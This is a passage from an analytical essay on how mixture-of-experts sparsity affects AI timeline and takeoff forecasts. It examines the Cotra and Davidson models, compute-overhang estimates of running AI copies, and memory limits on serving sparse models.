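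The totals in the table are uncertain because they are extrapolated from very small models. Varying the difference between the LSTM and transformer scaling exponents by 25% in either direction gives overall gains between 485x and 35,860x. The two largest changes still account for most of the gain.

The study also shows how a constant gain can look like continuing progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of expert models trained with growing budgets. The models' efficiency gain over dense transformers stays at a factor of 2, but their gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year because the advantage of transformers over LSTMs increases with budget. A forecaster who takes the 63% as the rate of innovation would predict steady improvement even though the design has stopped changing.

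In the framework of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), if capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, an innovation can shift the line up or make it steeper. A constant sparsity multiplier shifts it up, which helps developers equally at every budget. A multiplier that grows with the budget makes it steeper, as in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which treats scale-dependent progress as a larger exponent in the scaling law. For sparsity, the Apple equation implies a steeper line and the Amazon equation implies a flatter one, so a forecast spanning several powers of ten in compute can't safely assume either a constant or a growing multiplier.

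### Counting the gain twice

A forecaster can also count sparsity twice by applying a separate multiplier for it to a rate of algorithmic progress that already includes it. The AI Futures trends in coding speed and revenue come from systems that companies use, so they already reflect whatever sparsity those systems have. Epoch AI's rate comes from vision models, but Epoch AI uses it to represent all future innovations, so multiplying the result by 3 for expert layers would also count sparsity twice.

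Even gains that researchers measure separately can't simply be multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains of the individual components they tested and got 21.7x over LSTMs, but the complete modern transformer was only 7.9x more efficient than LSTMs. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern model than it did in its original setting, which makes its replacement look too valuable. The same could happen with expert layers, because their gain depends on the rest of the design.

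Using total instead of active parameters in the training formula causes a larger error. For DeepSeek-V3 it gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10²⁴, a difference equal to 1.8 years of growth in training compute. The risk is greatest for closed models, because outsiders have to estimate their training compute. In a 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's takeoff model, a successor to Cotra's forecast, John Crox estimated the effective compute of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by using their prices as a proxy for parameters. Prices reflect both total and active parameters, so the ratio between them can affect a forecast's starting point even if the forecast's equations don't include parameters.

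### When data is short or the task is not prediction

The multipliers of 3 and 6 come from experiments in which the models had enough data. In Nesov's forecast for 2028, training would require about 630 trillion tokens at a ratio of 8 and 900 trillion at a ratio of 30, but the supply is 200 trillion.

He forecast that training compute would rise 15-fold between 2026 and 2028 and that the higher ratio should double the value of that compute, for a 30-fold gain in effective compute. He guessed that the data shortage would reduce this gain to 20-fold. If sparsity accounts for the whole loss, raising the ratio from 8 to 30 multiplies effective compute by only 1.3 instead of 2, and is worth 0.2 years instead of 0.4. But a dense model with the same budget would also run short of data, so part of the loss is not due to sparsity.

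The scaling equations give a more favourable answer. At 10²⁰ FLOP, they imply that a dense model needs about four times the compute to match a sparse model with a ratio of 8 trained on the same tokens. Both equations have a separate term for tokens, so for a given sparse model this advantage stays the same however few tokens there are. Neither equation includes the effect of repeating data, so real models may behave differently. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, expert models kept their lead on repeated data.

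A multiplier based on loss may also be too high for a forecast about programming. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, extra experts eventually lowered Python scores even as the loss improved. If the same pattern holds for large models after reinforcement learning, sparsity should move the forecast date of the automated coder by less than a loss-based multiplier would imply.

### The track record of Cotra's forecast

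Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so nobody can yet check her median forecast of 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander instead compares it with current expectations, which he places between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He thinks her framework held up well but her date was about twenty years too late.

Alexander mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year, while later estimates put it at 200%. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on the other main parts of her model. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, a gain of about 70% a year. She lowered the rate because she expected slower progress on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark.

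The total growth rate is less clear. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but he also gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's estimate for physical compute alone. According to Epoch AI's guide to her forecast, Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years, compute prices would halve every two and a half years and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. Together these imply growth by a factor of only about 2.5 a year, the same rate that Crox reports for Davidson's model. Alexander puts actual growth at a factor of 10.7 a year, and Crox puts it at about 12.

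Alexander describes the forecast as spanning about twelve orders of magnitude, starting from the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3. The table shows roughly how much each error matters by dividing those twelve orders of magnitude by different growth rates. It ignores the faster growth Cotra expected before 2025 and the limits she placed on later growth.

| Assumptions | Years needed from 2020 |
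|---|---|
| Cotra's growth rate, about 2.5x a year | 30 |
| Same, but algorithmic efficiency triples every year | 16 |
| All growth at the later estimate, 10.7x a year | 12 |
| Cotra's growth rate, requirement 5.3 times higher | 32 |
| Cotra's growth rate, requirement 8 times lower | 28 |
| Cotra's growth rate, requirement 42 times lower | 26 |

Correcting the growth rates brings the date forward by about 18 years, and most of that comes from algorithmic progress. Changing the parameter ratio to 8 moves the date by anywhere from two years later to four years earlier. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 18, the range is two and a half years later to almost six years earlier. If effective compute grew 10.7x a year, each of these shifts would be less than half as large. The parameter ratio therefore can't explain most of the error.

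Alexander goes further and argues that the choice of biological comparison hardly mattered either. That is true of Cotra's average, because her high and low estimates roughly cancel out, but the individual estimates differ widely. In Epoch AI's guide, her estimates for the shortest and longest training horizons centre on about 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP. Closing that 100,000-fold gap would take almost 13 years at her growth rate and about 5 years at the later one.

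The training requirement also matters more in Crox's report card than Alexander's summary suggests. Davidson's model originally predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. When Crox changed only the growth rates, the date moved to late 2034. Changing only the requirement moved it to 2032, and changing both moved it to late 2028. He lowered the requirement by a factor of 5,000 because he judged that AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That judgement is debatable and has nothing to do with parameter counts, but the results show that a large enough error in the requirement can matter as much as an error in growth. A ratio of 8 has an effect of at most a factor of 42, which is less than half as large as the factor of 5,000 on a logarithmic scale.

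Sparsity probably contributed more to Cotra's error through algorithmic progress than through the parameter ratio. At 30% a year, efficiency would have risen by a factor of 4.8 between 2020 and 2026. If expert layers multiplied efficiency by 3, they would account for 70% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. If they multiplied it by 6, they would exceed the whole increase. Neither figure includes other improvements in training methods.

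## What sparsity does to takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. One argument for a fast takeoff is that training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained a human-level model can use the same chips to run a very large number of copies. If the copies do AI research, the company's research workforce grows many times over almost at once.

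devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, put a number on this. A compute overhang exists if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software for them. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 24,000 H100 chips. One H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens per second with that model. If each copy works at 40 tokens per second, a chip can run 50 copies and the cluster 1.2 million. devrandom assumed that similar ratios would hold for a human-level model.

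Llama 3 is dense. For a sparse model, counting by arithmetic and counting by memory can give very different numbers of copies.

### From copies to research labour

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. Both milestones require enough chips to run AI in place of every person who does those tasks.

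Davidson's best guess is that the second milestone takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, 10³⁶ FLOP instead of 10³² with 2020 algorithms. In his model, crossing this gap takes about 12 years with human investment alone. Once AI does part of the research, hardware and software improve faster and the time falls to about 5 years. The median over 10,000 simulations with varied inputs is about 3 years.

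*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives hardware research and software research each a production function that combines capital, human labour and effective compute. If AI automates half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. If the AI systems also do far more work on their half than people did, output can rise up to eightfold before the tasks that still need people limit it. Davidson thinks full automation would multiply the cognitive labour in software research by more than ten and probably lead to superintelligence in less than a year.

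Davidson treats the compute needed for training and for running as separate inputs, neither of which specifies a parameter count. Training takes 10³⁶ FLOP, and running one human-level AI takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10²⁰ seconds, or about 3 trillion years of work by one AI. If the chips did the training in four months, they could then run almost 10 trillion AIs at once. Davidson also arrives at about 10 trillion, with some further assumptions. A comment on *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* makes the same comparison in working time, finding that training takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one AI for 2,000 hours.

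*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, starts from a particular model and particular chips. Dean expected the largest training run to reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2027, roughly a thousand times GPT-4's training compute and a year earlier than in Nesov's forecast. From this he "naively" predicted about 10 trillion active parameters, which implies 33 training tokens per active parameter, close to the 40 that Nesov uses for a dense model. To estimate running costs, Dean assumed a "dense-equivalent" model of 10 trillion parameters, reasoning that any expert model can be converted to a dense model that costs the same to run.

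He assumed that the leading company would spend 6% of its compute on running AI researchers.

| | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 430 |
| Dense-equivalent parameters | 10T | 2T |
| Speed of AI research relative to no AI help | 4x | 2,000x |

Dean's summary gives a higher figure for the end of the year, about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. He didn't raise the 6% share, because more AI researchers would only compete for the compute they need for experiments. In his forecast, experiments take 4% of the company's compute in 2024 and 35% by the end of 2027.

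Some readers of devrandom's post doubted that copies add up in this way. One said that a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 working together had not come close to the intelligence one might expect of a much later model. Others pointed out that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that the world already has 8 billion human minds. devrandom replied that the company could improve one copy and immediately share the improvement with all the others, which people can't do. Sparsity affects how many copies there are and how fast they work, but these arguments apply equally to dense and sparse models.

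### Three generated tokens for each training token

With A active parameters and D training tokens, training costs 6AD and each generated token costs 2A. A budget as large as the training run therefore generates

6AD / 2A = 3D tokens.

The ratio of training computation to computation per generated token doesn't depend on total parameter count, and the active count cancels out. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens can therefore generate 300 trillion with the computation used to train it, whatever its size or sparsity. A reader of devrandom's post made a similar point. If a model has ten times the parameters but the same training data, it takes ten times as much computation both to train and to run, so the ratio stays the same. In practice, larger models get more data, so the ratio rises.

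Sparsity can still change the result through D, because sparse models do best with more training tokens per active parameter. Nesov uses 40 tokens per active parameter for a dense model, 120 at a total-to-active ratio of 8, and 240 at a ratio of 30. The table applies these values to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, his estimate for the largest training run behind a 2026 model.

| | Dense | Ratio of 8 | Ratio of 30 |
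|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 2.3T | 1.3T | 0.95T |
| Total parameters | 2.3T | 10.7T | 28.5T |
| Training tokens | 93T | 160T | 230T |
| Tokens generated with the same compute | 280T | 480T | 680T |
| Weights at 4 bits per parameter | 1.2 TB | 5.4 TB | 14 TB |

The sparsest model generates about 2.4 times as many tokens as the dense one, but its weights take up 12 times as much memory. Dean's figures imply that a person thinks at about 10 words per second. If each copy runs at a similar speed, 10 tokens per second, and the company uses the cluster for another three months, as long as the training took, the company could run 3.5 million copies of the dense model, 6.1 million of the model with a ratio of 8, or 8.7 million of the model with a ratio of 30. This assumes that the chips are as busy generating text as they were during training.

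These are far fewer copies than Davidson's 10 trillion. At 10 tokens per second, his 10²⁰ seconds of running time would produce 10²¹ tokens. To match that, a language model would need a third as many training tokens, which is about two million times the 160 trillion in the table. His large number of AIs therefore comes from Cotra's assumption that a transformative model might need an extremely long training run. In his simulations, the supply of chips for running AI rarely limits automation, but it could if human-level AI comes from a language model trained in the usual way. Six million copies would greatly outnumber the tens of thousands of people who work on the software of leading AI systems. But even the 60 million copies that ten such clusters could run would be too few to replace everyone in the world who does cognitive work, as Davidson's second milestone requires.

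Davidson also warns that if human-level AI takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. This follows if running the AI still takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, since 10²⁸ FLOP would then cover only 32,000 years of work. But a language model with a ratio of 8, trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, would have about 3.7 trillion active parameters. At 10 tokens per second it would need 7.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, less than a hundredth of Davidson's figure, so 10²⁸ FLOP would cover about 4 million years. A model that takes less compute to train usually takes less to run, so a forecaster shouldn't choose the two amounts independently.

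The effective number of copies falls quickly if each one needs a long time to think. Davidson cites an OpenAI result that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He thinks companies could use this to reach full automation with a training run 10 to 1,000 times smaller, by using more compute to run the model. But if each copy had to make 100 attempts at everything, the 6.1 million copies would do the work of only 61,000. After OpenAI released its first reasoning models, a comment listed in *All of devrandom's Comments + Replies* suggested that human-level AI might at first be expensive to run, which "would mean much less overhang".

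### The same ability with less training compute

The table above compares models with equal training budgets, so the sparse ones are also more capable. For takeoff speed, comparing models of equal ability is more useful, because the workforce grows when a model first becomes good enough to do research.

Suppose a sparse model needs m times less training compute than a dense one to reach the same loss, and its best number of tokens per active parameter is m times higher. Training compute is C = 6AD, where A is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the dense model uses k tokens per active parameter, it trains on D = √(kC / 6) tokens. For the sparse model, k becomes mk and C becomes C / m, so D stays the same. Since 6AD falls by a factor of m, A must also fall by a factor of m.

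| Models with equal loss | Dense | Ratio of 8 (m = 3) | Ratio of 30 (m = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Active parameters | 2.3T | 0.78T | 0.39T |
| Total parameters | 2.3T | 6.2T | 11.6T |
| Training tokens | 93T | 93T | 93T |
| Tokens generated with the same compute as training | 280T | 280T | 280T |

Each copy of the sparse model takes m times less compute to run, but the company reaches the threshold with a cluster m times smaller, so it can run the same number of copies at that point as it could have on reaching the threshold with a dense model. Sparsity brings the date of reaching the threshold forward by roughly a year or less at recent growth rates.

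The result is different for a company that already owns the bigger cluster. If it has trained a dense human-level model and then finds a sparse design that works equally well, it can replace the dense model and run three or six times as many copies on the same chips.

Davidson's model also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train AI and the compute needed to run it by the same factor, which is what sparsity does if the premise holds. An innovation that only reduced the amount of training data would lower training compute but not the compute needed to run each copy, so his single software variable would overstate the number of copies.

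The premise is that the compute multiplier and the tokens per active parameter rise together, as they do in the readings from the Apple plots. The fitted equations match this only roughly. For dense and sparse models with equal loss, where the sparse model is trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, the Apple equation gives the sparse model about 16% fewer training tokens than the dense one at a ratio of 8 and 27% fewer at a ratio of 30. The Amazon equation gives 17% and 33% more. The number of copies would change by the same percentages, down under the Apple equation and up under the Amazon one, so "unchanged" is a reasonable central estimate. At the scale of real training runs, the equations differ much more on the multiplier, and the premise could be badly wrong.

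A shortage of data also breaks it. With enough data, Nesov's 2028 model would train on 900 trillion tokens, and the amount of compute used to train it could then generate 2,700 trillion. In his forecast, the model is larger and trains on only 420 trillion tokens, including repeats, so the same compute generates less than half as much text, about 1,300 trillion tokens.

Companies that train small models on many tokens can run more copies of them. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, so each model could generate just under 100 trillion tokens with the compute used to train it. But V4-Flash took only about a quarter as much compute to train, so a company could use the compute that trained V4-Pro to generate almost 400 trillion tokens with V4-Flash.

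Reinforcement learning raises the factor from 3 to 4 if the model generates each token before training on it. Generation uses 2A and training uses 6A, and the total of 8A is enough compute to generate four tokens later. Dean expects at least 90% of training compute in 2027 to go to training after the initial run. The factor still doesn't depend on the total parameter count.

Sparsity changes the duration of Davidson's takeoff only if the gain arrives between his two milestones. A gain that arrives earlier moves both dates by about the same amount. Raising the ratio from 8 to 30 roughly doubles effective compute, which covers 0.3 of the 4 orders of magnitude in his gap. At his best-guess average of 0.8 orders of magnitude per year, this shortens a five-year takeoff by four or five months. Counting that reduction would partly double count, because his rate of software progress is meant to include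 all such innovations.

### Memory, speed and idle chips

The memory limits on serving a model also apply to copies of it that do research, and the training cluster may be badly suited to running them. An operation count omits these limits because it includes only the cluster's total arithmetic capacity.

About 200,000 H100 chips could supply Nesov's 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If weights fill half the memory, as in his forecast, his timing formula gives the speed of each copy in a pipeline of H100 servers. The last row also assumes that each copy needs 25 gigabytes for its KV cache, as Dean's calculation for a larger model implies.

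| On 200,000 H100 chips | Dense | Ratio of 8 | Ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster output by counting FLOP | 35 million tokens/s | 61 million | 87 million |
| Servers needed to hold the model | 4 | 17 | 45 |
| Speed of each copy | 60 tokens/s | 17 | 6.5 |
| Cluster output limited by memory | 19 million tokens/s | 5 million | 2 million |

On these servers, the models rank in the opposite order from the one given by counting FLOP. The sparsest model produces the least text instead of the most, and each copy of it works at less than the speed of human thought. The last row is a rough estimate, because sparse models with fewer active parameters would probably have smaller caches, and spreading experts across servers, as DeepSeek does, would avoid some of the waiting in the pipeline. Even so, the cluster that trained a very sparse model could clearly fall far short of running millions of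 copies of it.

Newer hardware removes most of the penalty. Either the dense model or the one with a ratio of 8 would fit in half the memory of a GB200 rack, so each copy could reach about 125 tokens per second. The model with a ratio of 30 would need three racks and reach about 60 tokens per second. The number of copies a company gains when it finishes training therefore depends on whether it has new racks to run them on.

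Dean took memory into account. His forecast relies on a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, which could hold a 10-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits plus the caches for 440 copies, each running at 45 tokens per second. To get faster copies, he spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies, which raises their speed to 1,350 tokens per second. His forecast lies between these extremes.

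His dense-equivalent size doesn't show the effect of sparsity, though. With a ratio of 8, the same training budget gives a model with about 5.3 trillion active parameters and 42 trillion in total. Its weights take up 21 terabytes, too much for one chip. On groups of four chips, the company could still run about 430 copies per chip at 45 tokens per second, almost as many as before. But the highest speed on ten chips would fall from 1,350 to about 340 tokens per second, because the chips would have to read four times as many weights per pass. The lower top speed matters for research steps that have to be done in sequence, since running more copies can't shorten them.

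Dean also leaves arithmetic out of this calculation, and sparsity helps his forecast by reducing the amount needed. In early 2027, his 300,000 copies generate 69 million tokens per second. A dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second for that, but his budget of 400,000 H100-equivalents provides at most 8 × 10²⁰ in 8-bit arithmetic. The model with a ratio of 8 would need 7.3 × 10²⁰, which fits only if the chips are almost never idle. Chips that calculate twice as fast with 4-bit numbers would make the forecast feasible for the sparse model, but barely feasible for the dense one.

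Chips are idle for much of generation. A reader of devrandom's post estimated that well-optimised systems generate tokens 3 to 10 times less efficiently than they read them. Elsewhere in his forecast, Dean assumes that chips achieve 10% of their peak when they serve customers and 30% on average across the company's work. If generation uses the chips a third as well as training does, the same chip time yields D tokens instead of 3D, and if it uses them a tenth as well, 0.3D. devrandom's 2,000 tokens per second would require an H100 to run at 28% of its peak, which is high for generation.

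Another reader thought memory would be the main constraint on devrandom's million copies. If human-level AI needs about 100 trillion parameters, and each copy's cache takes up 1% as much memory as the weights, a million copies would need about 10 million GPUs. This objection is serious for dense models, but the percentage is misleading for a sparse model because the cache belongs to the attention blocks, and adding experts doesn't enlarge it. A model with 100 trillion total parameters and a total-to-active ratio of 30 has about 3 trillion active parameters, and its cache would be closer to that of a 3-trillion-parameter dense model.

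The same reader noted that an AI agent has to keep consulting what it has already read. With GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, a programming request that filled the 128,000-token context cost about $1.25 for the input and $0.03 for a thousand tokens of output. If a copy has to process its whole context again at each step, most of the 3D tokens go to reading rather than new work. Storing the cache avoids this but takes up the memory that limits the number of copies.

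### Identical copies and specialised experts

In the discussion of devrandom's post, one participant objected that 1.2 million identical copies would waste predictive power, because specialised models would be better at their own subjects. The participant expected expert models to outperform "single giant models" for the same reason, although they would need more and more storage and cost more to run.

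The participant argued that a model learns whatever reduces its loss the most. Suppose only 1% of the training data is genetic sequences. A fact about one position in half of all mammalian genomes then has to compete for the model's capacity with a huge number of tiny facts about language, such as how the year of writing affects whether "crying" or "sobbing" follows "literally". The participant estimated that this language fact improves predictions by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits per word. With separate experts, facts about genomes would compete only with each other. If the training data accidentally included a file of scrambled passwords, only one expert would waste capacity memorising them.

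Another participant doubted that specialised models would be better, and thought the point irrelevant to whether copies can cooperate. Large training clusters already combine what thousands of chips learn from different data, and a fleet of copies could do the same. Each copy would send its difficult cases to a central group of a few thousand GPUs, which would keep training the model and send back updates. A company with several specialised models could do this within each model family. The participant also said one can often think of expert models as a bunch of smaller dense models, and expected earlier findings about compressing large models after training to apply to them similarly.

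Both participants, like Karnofsky in his analogy with mice, treated experts as more separate than they are; nobody can reserve an expert for genetics. But the first participant was right that extra experts give a model more room for facts, as the recall tests on released models later showed. The prediction about the resources needed to run a model was right for memory but wrong for arithmetic.

In a takeoff, a company therefore doesn't have to choose between identical copies and specialised ones. Every copy of a sparse expert model has access to all the experts, and an update still works for the whole fleet. This takes more memory in each deployment, but the company doesn't need a separate model for each subject.

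### Adding experts on fixed hardware

Davidson thinks human-level AI would more likely than not set off a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms faster and faster without new chips. Total AI output would rise by several orders of magnitude. He expects the first doubling of software efficiency to take a month or less. Some of these gains could come from adding more experts, which raises effective compute without raising training compute.

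Memory limits how much effective compute a developer can gain by making models sparser. Under Nesov's assumptions, two GB200 racks can serve at most 27 trillion total parameters at 80 tokens per second. A model trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP has 10.7 trillion parameters if its ratio of total to active parameters is 8. Filling the remaining memory with experts would raise the ratio to about 28 and multiply effective compute by 1.9. The gain is smaller in the 2028 forecast, where Nesov's 240-trillion-parameter model could grow to the memory cap of 442 trillion, at a ratio of about 60. That would multiply effective compute by roughly 1.4 if the trend in the Apple plots continued that far.

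A company could fit more parameters by accepting slower copies. At 20 tokens per second, still about twice the speed of human thought, the pipeline could have 11 GB200 racks and hold about 150 trillion parameters. The ratio would then be close to 300, far beyond anything in the scaling experiments, and the training data would run short at a much lower ratio. Extrapolating the Apple readings anyway gives a further 6- or 7-fold gain over a ratio of 8, less than one order of magnitude, and the slower copies would offset some of that gain by slowing research.

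Dean expected the most capable model to shrink from 10 trillion dense-equivalent parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, in a software-driven takeoff, as better algorithms and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) reproduced the same abilities at a smaller size. This would free memory, which the company could use for more copies, faster copies or more experts. Total parameters might rise for a while even on fixed hardware if AI researchers found ways to store each expert in less space. The extra experts would depend on those discoveries, so sparsity would not be an independent source of growth.

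AI researchers would also have to find out which sparse designs work at full scale. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* reports the sceptics' objection that research on algorithms needs compute for experiments, however clever the researchers are. The objection is particularly strong for sparsity, because small experiments have not settled how much it helps in large training runs. On a fixed cluster, every large test run takes chips from the copies doing the research. Davidson himself lists training runs lasting several months among the things that could slow the process.

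Companies would also start from different hardware. Nesov argued in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that without Google's chips or another alternative to NVIDIA's, OpenAI could not serve a flagship model with a competitive total parameter count until late 2028 or 2029, apart from a period in 2026. Two companies with equal training compute could therefore enter a software-only takeoff with very different limits on total parameters. The company with less memory per scale-up system would have to use a denser model, which needs more arithmetic per token for the same ability, so it would run fewer copies on the same compute.
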